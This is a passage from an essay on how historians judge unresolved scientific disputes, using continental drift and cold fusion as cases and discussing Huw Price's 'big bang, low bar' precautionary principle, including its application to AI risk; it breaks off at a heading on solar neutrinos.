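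In 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor wells up along mid-ocean ridges, spreads to both sides and sinks again at deep trenches. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so a spreading sea floor should carry parallel stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. Surveys had confirmed these stripes by 1966. Over the next two years geophysicists combined these results into plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large rigid plates that carry the continents as they move. The dispute ended without unanimous agreement, and *The shifting fortunes of drift* (Times Higher Education, 2000) recalls that some prominent American academics still rejected the theory in the late 1970s.

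### Histories by the participants

The last edition of Wegener's book, which appeared in French after his death as *La genèse des continents et des océans* (Wegener, 1937), opens with a short chapter on where the idea came from. Wegener dates his own first thought to 1910 and admits he dismissed it as improbable. He then lists others who had written something similar. In 1857, Green had described pieces of crust floating on a liquid core. The astronomer William Pickering thought America had torn away from the Old World when the moon broke off from the Earth. In 1910, the American geologist Frank Taylor had described Greenland separating from North America almost exactly as Wegener did.

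This list grew as people wrote to Wegener. Green does not appear in the corresponding pages of the 1924 English translation, which Krill reprints in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (2011). In both versions, Wegener says that no one has yet studied the history of the question and that he does not intend to. He also says that he read all these authors only after working out the main lines of his theory, and that Taylor was really looking for the cause of mountain ranges and treated moving continents as secondary. Both claims may be true, but Wegener had a stake in them because some Americans were calling his theory the Taylor-Wegener theory.

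Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist who had compared his country's rocks with South America's, published *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937. He listed eleven precursors of the theory of drift, going back to Francis Bacon in 1620. Pellegrini (2019) remarks that all stories about continental drift begin with Wegener in 1912, which is true of most later accounts but not of du Toit's. The long list may have helped him show that drift was more than one man's eccentricity.

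Du Toit also gave two reasons why the hypothesis had so few wholehearted supporters. Drift "cuts at the basis of customary geological interpretations", which made it unwelcome, and nobody had found a force able to move a continent. He called the second objection serious, but pointed out that nobody had an adequate explanation of past ice ages either.

Du Toit sent copies of *Our Wandering Continents* to friends and opponents, and some of them corrected his history. Master's *The reception of "Our Wandering Continents" (1937)* quotes their letters. Taylor, who was dying and losing his sight, thanked du Toit for recognising him as the first to put drift "on a firm scientific basis". Reginald Daly of Harvard protested that du Toit had not counted him among the sympathisers, although he had been "imploring" American geologists for 18 years to take the idea seriously. A historian writing decades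 later gets no such letters, but Taylor and Daly, like Wegener, cared about their own places in the story, and their corrections are also evidence of that.

The early account that has held up best is C. E. Wegmann's *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift in the Arctic Regions* (1948). Wegmann, a geologist who had worked in Greenland, wrote it to tell polar explorers what to look for, and included a short history of the hypothesis. He was also a participant, and had proposed a former position for Greenland in 1935. Yet he gave both versions of how Wegener got the idea, one from a map and the other from watching ice drift past Greenland, without choosing between them. He noted that Wegener had seen such ice by 1908, and admitted that nobody knew how most of the precursors had reached the idea.

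Wegmann criticised careless supporters of drift. He complained that some biologists had Greenland moving about "like a ferry-boat" to pick up animals from other continents. Different reconstructions put the same Greenland fjord in places nearly 1,300 kilometres apart, and du Toit had placed Greenland in two different positions in one book. But Wegmann did not conclude that drift was false. Most of the evidence lay under the sea, where no one could yet study it in detail, so each side was filling an unknown area with unproved hypotheses. He thought this explained why the debate was deadlocked and bad-tempered, and he expected that research on the sea floor might settle it.

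He correctly identified where an answer might be found, without saying what it would be. He expected the evidence to come from sediment samples and soundings of the rock below, and did not foresee the magnetic stripes.

### What professional historians left alone

Wegener, du Toit and Wegmann were earth scientists. Professional historians seem to have written very little about drift before the 1960s. As late as 1948, Wegmann suggested that someone might one day write a dissertation on how Wegener's theory had changed. Frankel, a philosopher, recalls that when he took up the subject in the mid-1970s, no philosopher of science had begun to examine it.

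This silence about Wegener is weak evidence that historians thought drift was false, because they also neglected geologists whose theories everyone accepted. Mott Greene, a historian and biographer of Wegener, writes in the foreword to Frankel's history that thousands of researchers study the history of evolutionary biology and modern physics, but at most a few score study the history of the earth sciences. Most major figures in the earth sciences have never had a biographer.

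By the time historians wrote about the dispute, evidence had been lost. Wegener's manuscripts and papers were lost or destroyed in 1945, and only a few hundred letters survive. Taylor died in 1938 and du Toit in 1948. A historian could have interviewed Taylor in 1935 without knowing whether continents move. Frankel later questioned Wegmann and other survivors, but by then they knew how the dispute had ended, and Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight give reason to distrust people's memories of what they had expected.

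### Wegener's changing reputation

Around 1952, meteorologists knew Wegener for explaining how ice crystals grow in cold clouds, and polar explorers knew him for the Greenland expedition on which he died in 1930. Edward Bailey, a British geologist sympathetic to continental drift, wrote in 1952 that Wegener might yet prove to have made "the greatest geological discovery of all time", although most geologists and physicists treated him as "a mere purveyor of nonsense".

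Twenty years later the editors of the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, a standard reference work, gave Wegener an entry because interest in drift had revived, as Greene explains in a supplement to that entry, *Wegener, Alfred Lothar*. Keith Bullen, who wrote the original entry, presented him as a scientist with a strong interest in geology and geophysics and passed over his career in meteorology.

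Between 1909 and 1912 Wegener published almost forty papers, many of them on levels in the atmosphere where temperature and pressure change suddenly. In late 1910 he saw in a new atlas that the outlines of South America and Africa matched 200 metres below sea level as well as at the coast. Greene argues that a man preoccupied with layers of air was ready to see the continents and the ocean floor as two layers of the Earth. This is Greene's inference, since Wegener's own chapter mentions only the map and the fossils. If Greene is right, then by omitting the atmospheric work Bullen left out the source of the idea that earned Wegener his entry. Wegener's papers on the atmosphere were as available in 1970 as in 1952, but the standing of drift had changed.

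Biographies of du Toit show a similar change. T. W. Gevers, a former colleague, published a life of du Toit in 1949, and Fuller (1999) wrote a shorter one, *Alex Logan du Toit*. Gevers thought that drift "probably has passed its zenith" and might be rejected completely. Fuller calls it tragic that du Toit did not live to see his faith in drift vindicated. Although plate tectonics proved Gevers's forecast wrong, Fuller still reuses his photographs and stories, including his observation that du Toit treated first-year students and famous scientists alike.

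### The vindicated outsider

The popular story of continental drift is about one man against a profession. In the Discover magazine article *Continental Drift*, Cottier describes a scientist who "withstood a lifetime of ridicule" and froze to death decades before his peers recognised him as a visionary.

Wegener met ridicule, but the debate over drift became heated only in the 1920s. He had first spoken about drift in public at 31, and he died at about 50. Greene describes him as influential and well connected throughout his career, with a professorship from 1924 and a book published in several languages. He also had distinguished supporters, including Daly at Harvard.

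Krill, a geologist, tells a more combative version. His book is a very clear case of Whig history, and it opens with "team rosters" of those who thought the continents were fixed and those who thought they moved. He says in his preface that he began by feeling that the rejection of drift was a scandal, that people naturally look for cover-ups in a scandal, and that "I found what I was looking for."

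One of Krill's cases concerns Schuchert, who taught at Yale and wrote a leading textbook with Carl Dunbar. In the 1941 edition, they replaced an old map of ancient glaciers with one that lacked the arrows showing which way the ice had flowed in South Africa. The arrows favoured drift, and Krill argues that Schuchert knew this and left them out on purpose.

Anyone can check that the arrows are missing, but the motive is harder to establish. In December 1937 Schuchert had written to du Toit that "surely you have presented the drift theory in its best form", and praised his honesty. He could still have kept the evidence from students, but the letter does not read as though he wanted to suppress the case for drift. Krill's inference is also much more convincing because geologists later found that the continents move. If the continents had turned out to be fixed, the missing arrows would probably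 look like ordinary simplification. To prove Krill's charge, a historian would need a letter or draft in which Schuchert gave his reasons.

A related mistake is to date the proof too early. The Scientist's *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time* asserts that du Toit's book had "effectively proved" drift by 1937, though most geoscientists remained unaware of it. But some leading opponents knew of the book, because du Toit had sent it to them. Walter Bucher of Cincinnati told him that he was "profoundly gratified" by the facts in it but doubted that they required drift. Bucher had seen the evidence, so a historian has to explain his doubt by something other than ignorance.

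Later writers knew that the continents had moved, but some still misjudged which evidence had settled the question. The summary of *Alfred Wegener and the Hypothesis of Continental Drift*, a 1975 Scientific American article, dates the decisive new evidence to the 1960s and omits the magnetic work of the 1950s. Frankel admits that he too underestimated that work at first.

### Why geologists rejected drift

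Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, rejects the usual explanation that geologists opposed Wegener's theory because it had no mechanism. Scientists debated several mechanisms in the 1920s, and the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed one that resembles the modern account. In his proposal, heat from radioactivity makes the solid rock of the Earth's interior circulate slowly, and the currents drag the continents along. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, but opposition continued, especially in the United States.

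Oreskes gives three reasons why American geologists were hostile to drift. First, they believed that a good scientist keeps several hypotheses in play and lets observation choose between them, while Wegener seemed to start from his answer and collect support for it. Second, they were attached to a model of the floating crust in which high ground stands high because its rock is less dense. That model had predicted gravity across the United States very precisely. Drift implied that moving continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in some places, which the model did not allow. Third, they used the present to interpret the past. For example, they took tropical fossils as a sign of tropical latitudes, but if the continents had moved, the patterns of climate and animal life might once have been quite different.

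Frankel gives further evidence against the usual explanation. Geologists accepted plate tectonics almost at once, even though it describes how the plates move and does not explain what drives them. He concludes that the missing mechanism was never a good reason to reject drift, even if there were good reasons to reject particular mechanisms.

This shows that geologists could accept moving continents without an agreed cause, but the lack of one may still have mattered in the 1920s. People may demand a mechanism when the rest of the evidence is disputed and stop asking for one once the evidence is overwhelming. Du Toit, who had to answer the objection, thought it serious, and Frankel himself says the failure of Wegener's proposed forces was especially damaging.

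Oreskes's reasons also explain only part of the opposition. Geologists outside America objected to Wegener's method too. Philip Lake, a British geologist, began his 1922 review, *Wegener's Displacement Theory*, by warning that readers might be biased against the idea of moving continents because it was strange, or in favour of it because it removed so many difficulties. He then accused Wegener of advocating a cause instead of seeking the truth. Many Soviet geologists also rejected drift, and in Australia fixed continents remained popular into the 1960s. Frankel finds that opinion depended heavily on where geologists worked and what they studied. Those who studied the ancient glacial deposits of the southern continents tended to favour drift, while those who studied regions that seemed self-contained tended to reject it.

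These explanations can be combined, and neither requires anyone to have believed in drift because it was true. Frankel was struck by how similarly the two sides argued, each looking for difficulties in the other's solutions and preparing for attacks on its own. He could have made that observation in 1950, before plate tectonics. Du Toit anticipated part of Oreskes's explanation in 1937, when he wrote that drift was unwelcome because it undercut customary interpretations.

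### What Wegener got right and wrong

Plate tectonics confirmed some of Wegener's beliefs and contradicted others, so "Wegener was right" is only partly true.

| Part of Wegener's position | Present view |
|---|---|
| The continents have moved apart | Right |
| They once formed a single landmass | Right |
| Land bridges could not have sunk to the ocean floor | Right |
| Greenland and Europe separated in the most recent geological period | Wrong: they separated roughly 50 million years ago |
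| Greenland is moving away by metres a year | Wrong: plates move at average rates of 3 to 10 centimetres a year |
| The Earth's rotation and the tides push the continents | Wrong |
| Continents plough through the rock of the ocean floor | Wrong: plates carry continents and ocean floor together |

Some of the mistakes are connected. Because Wegener thought Greenland had broken away so recently, he needed it to move fast. At ten metres a year, a continent would travel 5,000 kilometres in half a million years; at five centimetres a year, it would take 100 million. Such fast movement should also be easy to measure, so Wegener turned to measurements of Greenland's longitude. His colleague J. P. Koch had warned in 1917 of "very serious uncertainty" in these figures, which gave an average drift of 9 metres a year for one period and 32 for the next. Wegener nevertheless announced in the last edition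 of his book that measurement had rigorously proved Greenland was still drifting.

In 1942 Ernest Esclangon, director of the Paris Observatory, reviewed twenty years of radio time signals between observatories. They implied that North America was moving away from Europe by about 15 centimetres a year. He did not consider this a notable movement, and it was far below the metres a year that Wegener's theory required. Esclangon was right that the continents were not moving by metres a year, although even 15 centimetres was too high. But his result did not refute drift, because slower continents could still have crossed the same distance in more time.

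### Which early statements survived

The following statements all date from before the magnetic evidence of the 1950s.

| Statement | Who made it | After plate tectonics |
|---|---|---|
| Readers may be biased in favour of moving continents as well as against them | Lake, 1922 | Stands |
| Time will prove the idea of drift generally correct | Du Toit, 1928 | Came true |
| No one has made a historical study of the idea | Wegener, 1929 | Stands, as a report on 1929 |
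| Measurement has rigorously proved that Greenland is drifting | Wegener, 1929 | Failed: the measurements were not good enough |
| Drift has few supporters partly because it undercuts customary interpretations | Du Toit, 1937 | Stands, and Oreskes gives a similar explanation |
| Research on the sea floor may decide the question | Wegmann, 1948 | Stands |
| Drift has probably passed its zenith | Gevers, 1949 | Failed |

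Most of the surviving statements describe what people thought and did, or what kind of evidence would help, and could be made without knowing whether continents move. Du Toit's 1928 forecast is an exception. It came true, and he had good geological evidence for it, but a historian who repeated it as established fact in 1928 would have been taking his side in an open dispute. Its later success does not change that. Similarly, the failure of Gevers's forecast does not show that he reasoned badly, because support for drift was low in 1949 and he said only "probably".

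The statements that proved wrong could have been accurate with small changes. Gevers could have written that drift had lost supporters since the 1920s, without predicting its future. Wegener could have written that Danish surveyors had reported a westward shift of Greenland, and included the likely error in their measurements.

Historians also need what the philosopher Arthur Danto called narrative sentences, which describe an event by reference to something that happened later. "In 1907 Pickering anticipated part of Wegener's theory" is one. Nobody could have written it before Wegener published in 1912, but historians could use it from then on, whether or not his theory was true. "In 1912 Wegener discovered that the continents move" is also a narrative sentence when it credits him with founding what became plate tectonics, but it also claims that the continents do move. A historian in 1948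 could use the sentence about Pickering but was not yet justified in using the one about Wegener.

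## Cold fusion: histories begun within months of the claim

Professional historians began studying cold fusion less than six months after the claim. They had not taken up continental drift until about sixty years after Wegener proposed it, when most of his papers no longer existed.

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, in a small glass cell at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, and the deuterium had soaked into a palladium electrode. They said some of the cells gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, announced a much weaker effect, and a quarrel over priority began. Laboratories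 around the world rushed to repeat the Utah experiment. Teams at Georgia Tech and Texas A&M announced partial confirmations, then withdrew them. On 1 May a group from Caltech told the American Physical Society in Baltimore that it had found no fusion, and pointed out errors that could account for the heat. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy advised against special funding. By the following spring most physicists considered the matter closed.

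Physicists had a particular reason to doubt the claim, because cells heated by fusion should have given off enormous numbers of neutrons. According to the accepted theory, about half of all fusions between deuterium nuclei produce a neutron and half produce tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Fusions that produce ordinary helium are about ten million times rarer. Pons told a congressional committee in April that the heat was about a billion times greater than the fusion products could explain. He inferred that an unknown nuclear process was at work, while most physicists concluded that the heat measurements were wrong.

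### The Cornell archive

In August 1989 the National Science Foundation (1989) gave Cornell University $11,092 to collect documents about cold fusion. According to the grant summary, the episode would interest scholars whether or not the claims turned out to be valid. The summary also gives two reasons for collecting the documents quickly. Scientists were arguing by fax and electronic mail, which they would soon delete, and accounts written after "consensus has formed and the facts have been settled" tend to "reconstruct" events in creative ways.

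Bruce Lewenstein, who taught communication at Cornell, built the archive with the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, William Dougan and others. According to AIP's catalogue entry, *Cornell University cold fusion archive, 1989-1993*, it holds manuscripts, press clippings, broadcast recordings, some physical objects, and taped interviews with researchers, university administrators, press officers and journalists.

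The collectors were quick, but scientific opinion changed faster. When the grant began, three months after the Baltimore meeting, the government panel had already published a sceptical interim report. Many of the interviews therefore record what people remembered after opinion had turned against the claim. David Ansley, a reporter for the San Jose Mercury News, said in November 1989 that the physicists' hostility in Baltimore had surprised him, and that he had not thought they were right. His testimony is useful, but he gave it six months after the meeting, knowing how most physicists had judged the claim. The faxes and messages of April 1989 are free of this hindsight, which is a good reason to collect such documents before interviewing anyone.

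### Lewenstein's competing frames

Lewenstein used the archive for "Cold Fusion and Hot History" (1992), which also appeared in Czech as *Horká historie studené fúze* (Lewenstein, 1996). The Czech version describes the affair as a conflict between frames, a term he takes from sociology for a coherent point of view from which someone selects and presents information about events. Scientists reading technical papers, officials deciding on funds and newspaper readers following a quarrel had different pictures of cold fusion, and each picture seemed complete to the person who held it.

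Even the choice of names reflected a particular view of events. American reporters wrote of "Pons and Fleischmann", although Fleischmann was listed first on the paper and a graduate student, Marvin Hawkins, was also an author. Jones called his own work "piezonuclear fusion" to distinguish it from theirs. A historian who calls both "cold fusion" groups them in a way that Jones rejected.

Reporters were part of these events, although historians usually treat newspapers as a distorted reflection of science. Pons and Fleischmann had released few details, so students at Caltech worked out the size of the cell from a newspaper photograph, using Pons's fingers as a scale. Ansley faxed Jones's unpublished manuscript to scientists at Caltech and Stanford, then telephoned them for their opinions. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) criticized the gamma-ray evidence in *Nature*,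 relying on a spectrum from a television station in Utah.

The newspapers are also a poor guide to when scientists changed their minds. In mid-April the headlines were mostly favourable, with reports of support from Moscow, Stanford and Italy. But objections to both the theory and the experiments were circulating at a meeting of researchers in Erice, Sicily, on 12 April, which the American press hardly noticed. One participant, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote in *Nature* on 20 April that he had bet against confirmation. A historian with only American newspapers would conclude that opinion turned on 1 May in Baltimore, but many of the people doing the most thorough experiments had changed their minds at least a week earlier.

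A historian relying on newspapers would also date the end of cold fusion too early, to May 1989. Press coverage collapsed that month after the Baltimore meeting, where more than half of the audience left once Nathan Lewis of Caltech had spoken, but work in the laboratories continued. The first systematic discussion of the technical questions took place in Santa Fe three weeks after Baltimore, and it reached no agreement on whether there was an effect. Publication of technical papers peaked that summer, and by October 1991 there were more than 600.

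Lewenstein concludes that no simple criterion can rank the frames as better or worse, and that the event consists of their multiplicity. He is right that a historian cannot choose the physicists' frame simply because it belonged to physicists. But he settles many smaller questions in his article without ranking the frames. He writes that the Georgia Tech team made a basic error. Pons said that more than sixty laboratories had confirmed his results, and Lewenstein points out that many of the supposed confirmations never reached print, so historians can hardly document them. Both findings are compatible with either answer to whether cold fusion is real.

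### Two books from overlapping records

Frank Close and Eugene Mallove published books on cold fusion within months of each other in 1991. Both had interviewed participants, formally and informally, and had read the technical papers and press coverage.

Close, a British physicist, devoted most of *Too Hot to Handle* to Pons and Fleischmann and the errors in their first paper. Most seriously, he concluded that they had misreported their gamma-ray data. When hydrogen captures slow neutrons, it gives off gamma rays at about 2,200 kiloelectronvolts, so a peak at that energy would be evidence of fusion. According to Nicholas Wade's review of the book in the London Review of Books, the manuscript Pons and Fleischmann sent to *Nature* the day after their press conference put the peak at 2,500. The paper they published in April put it at 2,200. Close did not allege fraud and allowed that incompetence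 might explain the discrepancy.

Mallove, a science writer, followed the later research in *Fire from Ice* and tried to explain why the scientific establishment had been so hostile. The hostility needed a separate explanation only if the evidence did not already justify it, so Mallove had to judge the evidence first. He later founded a magazine about cold fusion and similar claims.

Part of the disagreement between the books comes from the periods they cover. Whether somebody else found excess heat in 1990 is a separate question from whether the gamma-ray peak in the April 1989 paper was sound. Defenders of the field now also accept Close's judgment on the gamma rays. In *Gatekeeping*, a sympathetic history, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) write that Fleischmann and Pons "did blunder" over them and that their attempt to remedy the error was poor.

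John Huizenga, the chemist who co-chaired the government panel, published a third account in 1992, *Cold Fusion: The Scientific Fiasco of the Century*. He was a participant and an opponent, but his book includes evidence against his own side. He reports that his co-chair, the Nobel laureate Norman Ramsey, threatened at the panel's last meeting to resign unless the report included a preamble Ramsey had written. In it, Ramsey acknowledged that nobody could yet say categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved. The panel gave in, and Huizenga thought this weakened the report.

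Huizenga suggested that Ramsey had acted in deference to two other Nobel laureates, Julian Schwinger and Willis Lamb, who had proposed theories of cold fusion. The preamble, however, contains an argument. Supporters of cold fusion said that the experiments worked only some of the time, for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failure as a case in which the effect had not appeared. Ramsey may have been influenced by this argument, by his colleagues or by both, but Huizenga attributed the disagreement to personal loyalty even though the preamble gave a reason for it.

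### Research after rejection

Sociological studies of scientific disputes tend to end when the dispute does. In *Undead Science* (2002), the sociologist Bart Simon instead studied the researchers who carried on with cold fusion, holding conferences and exchanging results, after most of their profession had declared it dead. Work on a question can continue for decades after the dispute closes, and a history that ends at closure will miss that work.

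The physicist David Goodstein described the harm of working under these conditions. Goodstein was vice provost of Caltech, where the most effective critics worked, and a friend of Francesco Scaramuzzi, who led cold fusion research at an Italian government laboratory. In December 1993 he heard Scaramuzzi speak to the physicists of the University of Rome. Scaramuzzi reported that new experiments had answered Lewis's objections. He also reported that American and Japanese groups had found that excess heat almost always appeared when the palladium held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and never when it held fewer. The audience was polite, but Goodstein could tell from the questions that nobody had taken this in.

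In a 1994 essay that Messinger and colleagues quote at length, Goodstein called cold fusion a "pariah field". Its papers almost never appeared in refereed journals, so they escaped normal criticism. Its members felt besieged and did not criticise one another for fear of helping outsiders, and "crackpots flourish" in such conditions. This makes the later record hard to interpret. Sceptics can reasonably say that good evidence should have appeared by now if the effect were real, but rejection also removed the funding and scrutiny that would have produced good evidence for or against it.

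### A participant history with graded charges

Messinger, Metzler and Price insist that cold fusion is still an open question. They call their history "partial" in both senses, because it is incomplete and they are not detached. Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler belong to an MIT team that has US government funding for research in the field. Huw Price, a philosopher of science, has defended such research since 2015. They write about gatekeeping, which is how scientific institutions decide which claims deserve a hearing, and they bring three charges against the gatekeepers of 1989 and 1990.

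| Charge | Their confidence | What the charge depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The critics ignored the cost of being wrong, judged in haste and used ridicule | Near-certainty | What the critics knew and did at the time |
| They dismissed some interesting new science | High probability | Later experiments |
| They dismissed the source of an important technology | Significant probability, hard to assess | Later experiments and engineering |

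The grading is the paper's best feature. A reader who thinks the third charge absurd can still consider the first, which is a judgment of reasoning. Messinger and colleagues say this judgment does not depend on hindsight, since "behaviour can be reckless, even if no actual harm results from it." They are right, because a driver who speeds through a school zone is reckless even when no child is there.

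The charge rests partly on which question the government panel asked. The panel concluded that the experiments did not present convincing evidence of a useful source of energy. Messinger and colleagues reply that, with so much at stake, it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that nothing of interest was there. They compare this to a trial, where the court does not convict defendants for failing to prove their innocence.

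They also argue that most of the early failures were not replications. Pons and Fleischmann had not published details such as how they prepared the palladium or loaded it with deuterium, so other laboratories improvised. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher who supports the field, also says that Pons and Fleischmann reported heat from only 10–20% of their electrodes, while a well-known failed attempt at MIT used only one. If those figures are right, a test of one electrode would find nothing 80–90% of the time even if the effect were real. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a laboratory would have needed to test 14 to 29 electrodes.

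This weakens the early negative results without making the positive ones stronger. Pons and Fleischmann withheld the details, and an experiment that fails four times out of five for unknown reasons is hard to check. Messinger and colleagues accept much of this. They also fairly explain why *Nature* was so harsh. In June 1988 the journal had published a paper that seemed to support homeopathy, and its reputation had suffered, so nine months later its editor, John Maddox, had reason to be strict.

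"Near-certainty" is still too strong a description of the government panel's position. The Secretary of Energy had asked for the review because of the "potential benefits from practical fusion energy", and Ramsey's preamble said that even one short but valid period of cold fusion would be revolutionary. The panel opposed special programmes, but it was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments and specified better ways of measuring the heat. That looks like an attempt, perhaps a stingy one, to allow for the possibility of error. "Near-certainty" fits *Nature* better. In March 1990 one of its editors, David Lindley, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" might have finished cold fusion off sooner. He cited Lord Kelvin and Ernest Rutherford as models of confident dismissal, though both had been wrong.

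Elsewhere the paper relies on an outcome that has not happened yet. It calls the years from 1995 to 2014 "The Middle Ages" and those from 2015 to 2024 "The Renaissance". These headings are narrative sentences in short form, because a period can be a middle age only if a revival follows it. If the present interest fades, as earlier interest did, historians will need other names. The paper also calls the reaction of readers who find its open-mindedness foolish "pathological", and attributes it to the gatekeeping it describes. Some of these readers may have inherited a prejudice, but others may have looked at the evidence and found it poor, and their reaction alone does not show which.

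### The mainstream verdict and the newer experiments

Most physicists would agree with *The unscientific history of cold fusion* (2024), a conference paper listed among Oak Ridge National Laboratory's publications. Its abstract says that the 1989 claims "proved to be unfounded" and treats the affair as a lesson in what happens when scientists ignore the conventions of their profession.

The best evidence for that verdict comes from people who hoped to overturn it. Starting in 2015, Google paid about 30 researchers to re-examine cold fusion in about 12 projects, which were secret at first. In 2019 the teams reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effect. A null result from well-funded researchers who had years to work is stronger evidence than the hurried failed attempts of April 1989. But the teams added that the debunking had perhaps been premature, because nobody had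 yet convincingly created the conditions in which cold fusion was supposed to occur.

To a sceptic, the article reported one more failure. But Messinger, writing in the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, says it led him to take the field seriously for the first time. He and his co-authors now complain that Google's teams repeated the mistake of 1989 by calling their experiments replications when they lacked the original recipes.

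Some of the Google group continued, and in August 2025 they published a positive result of a different kind. *The Thunderbird Reactor* (Berlinguette, 2025) describes a bench-top machine that drives deuterium into one side of a palladium target with enough energy to cause fusion. When an electrochemical cell loads more deuterium into the other side, the fusion rate rises by 15%. The machine produces no net energy. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Philip Ball, a former editor at *Nature*, puts its consumption at more than ten trillion times what the fusion yields. He writes that the team "has now been vindicated", but also that its result does nothing to support the Utah claim. Both can be true, because the team had argued that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying.

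Other groups have looked for fusion at much lower energies. In *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, Karahadian and colleagues (2025) used palladium and titanium foils a quarter of a millimetre thick, with an electrochemical cell on one side and a deuterium beam on the other. They lowered the collision energy to 250 electronvolts and counted neutrons. Messinger and colleagues cite this work as an early success of a $10 million programme set up by ARPA-E, a US government energy research agency. The programme aims to find one experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat, and it prioritises detecting radiation because heat measurements had persuaded so few physicists.

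*Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) reports that the fusion rate in a metal target stops falling once the beam energy drops to a few thousand electronvolts. If fast deuterium nuclei from the beam were causing the fusion, the energy of the protons reaching the detector should change with the beam energy. At the lowest beam energies it stays the same, as though the fusing nuclei were nearly at rest, so the paper attributes these protons to fusion between nuclei that had already slowed down inside the metal. By August 2026, Physics World had covered the subject in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (Feldman, 2026), which reported evidence that the surroundings of deuterium affect how it fuses.

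These experiments give real support to the second of the three charges, that the critics dismissed some interesting science, but hardly any to the 1989 claim. All of them use a beam, and even 250 electronvolts is about ten thousand times the typical energy of a particle at room temperature. None reports the watts of unexplained heat that made Pons and Fleischmann famous. Claims of that sort still appear. *Measurement of radiant spectrum for excess heat generation* (2025) describes large excess heat from thin films of nickel and copper in hydrogen gas, and suggests that the process may differ fundamentally from conventional nuclear reactions.

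A historian writing in 2026 can therefore say that metals can raise the rate of deuterium fusion, and that no one has shown that the Utah cells produced any fusion. Saying "cold fusion was vindicated" conflates these two claims, just as saying "Wegener was right" conflates his claim that continents move with his explanation of why they move.

### Big bang, low bar

The first charge depends on a principle that Price calls "big bang, low bar": the worse the consequences of wrongly dismissing a possibility, the less likely it must be before one may ignore it. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the harm their errors would do. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing one could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid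 convicting the innocent.

A physicist could think cold fusion almost certainly false and still favour investigating it. Suppose an investigation costs *C* and missing a true claim would cost *L*. The investigation is worthwhile, on average, if its chance of finding something that would otherwise be missed is greater than *C*/*L*. If a new source of clean energy were worth $1 trillion, a $10 million programme like ARPA-E's would be worthwhile if that chance were greater than one in 100,000.

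Price came to cold fusion and to AI risk at about the same time. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls that in 2012, shortly after he began following cold fusion, he was planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Some of the dangers they wanted to study were reputed to be "a bit flakey". Price thought cold fusion was caught in what he called a reputation trap, in which anyone who takes a subject seriously loses standing, so nobody with standing examines it. He feared that a warning of catastrophe could go unexamined for the same reason. In 2017 the centre held a workshop on scientific mavericks, whose speakers included researchers on AI risk and on cold fusion.

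In 2019 Price began an essay on cold fusion with a safety rule that holds "from aviation to zoo-keeping". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) opens with the same rule in nearly the same words and applies it to AI. Price was again criticising *Nature*, which had published an editorial in June 2023 urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out a doomsday with the certainty that the stakes required, though he did not claim that one was likely. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggested that the acceptable risk from a technology that threatened the whole species should be lower still. He therefore placed the burden of proof mainly on those who would set the worry aside, and wrote that anyone who finds this unfair has not understood risk management.

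A better objection than unfairness is that the principle sets how improbable a claim must be before one may ignore it, but does not help in estimating that probability. If the stakes are high enough, almost any claim is too probable to ignore, and many claims have high stakes. Price saw the difficulty in 2015, when he asked whether science could avoid reputation traps without "opening the floodgates", and answered that he was not sure.

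His own essay of that year illustrates the problem. Its central example was Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who said he had a cold fusion reactor that produced useful heat. Price had bet a physicist friend a dinner on it. He cited two favourable tests by Swedish and Italian physicists, a US patent and a year-long trial in Florida. He wrote that a false positive would do very little harm, and he expected the field to become mainstream soon. After the Florida trial, Rossi's backers refused to pay an $89 million fee because they did not believe the results. The two sides went to court and settled in 2017. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm later that year and came away unconvinced. To his credit, he reprinted the essay in 2022 with light changes, so anyone can compare what he expected with what happened.

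Price can answer that the rule only required people to look at Rossi's machine, and that the backers did look. That is a good defence, but it means that the rule can justify only an inquiry, and any conclusion has to rest on the evidence.

The limit matters more for AI than for cold fusion, because Price and his co-authors count a missed benefit as a "big bang" too. In their history, the catastrophe is that the world may have missed out on clean energy. An enthusiast for AI could likewise argue that a pause in development might delay cures for diseases that kill millions, and that critics must show this to be nearly impossible before they dismiss it. Warnings about AI and warnings about a pause would then both have to meet only a low standard of evidence. Both possibilities deserve study, which is all that Price's 2023 paper strictly needs, but the principle is no help in deciding whether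 to slow down.

A historian can use it within that limit without knowing whether the catastrophe will come. Anyone can check now whether the 2023 *Nature* editorial considered the consequences of being wrong. The claim that the editors should have done so depends on Douglas's view of scientists' duties, and a historian who blames them for the omission should say so.

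## Solar neutrinos and gravitational waves: studies overtaken by an answer

Many people who wrote early accounts of continental drift and cold fusion had taken a side. Two sociologists of science, Harry Collins and his doctoral student Trevor Pinch, tried to study unfinished disputes in physics without assuming that anyone was right. Collins began in 1972 by studying a physicist's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Pinch later studied the neutrinos that seemed to be missing from the Sun. Physicists found the answers only after both had published, so readers can now check how well these deliberately impartial studies hold up.

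### The missing neutrinos

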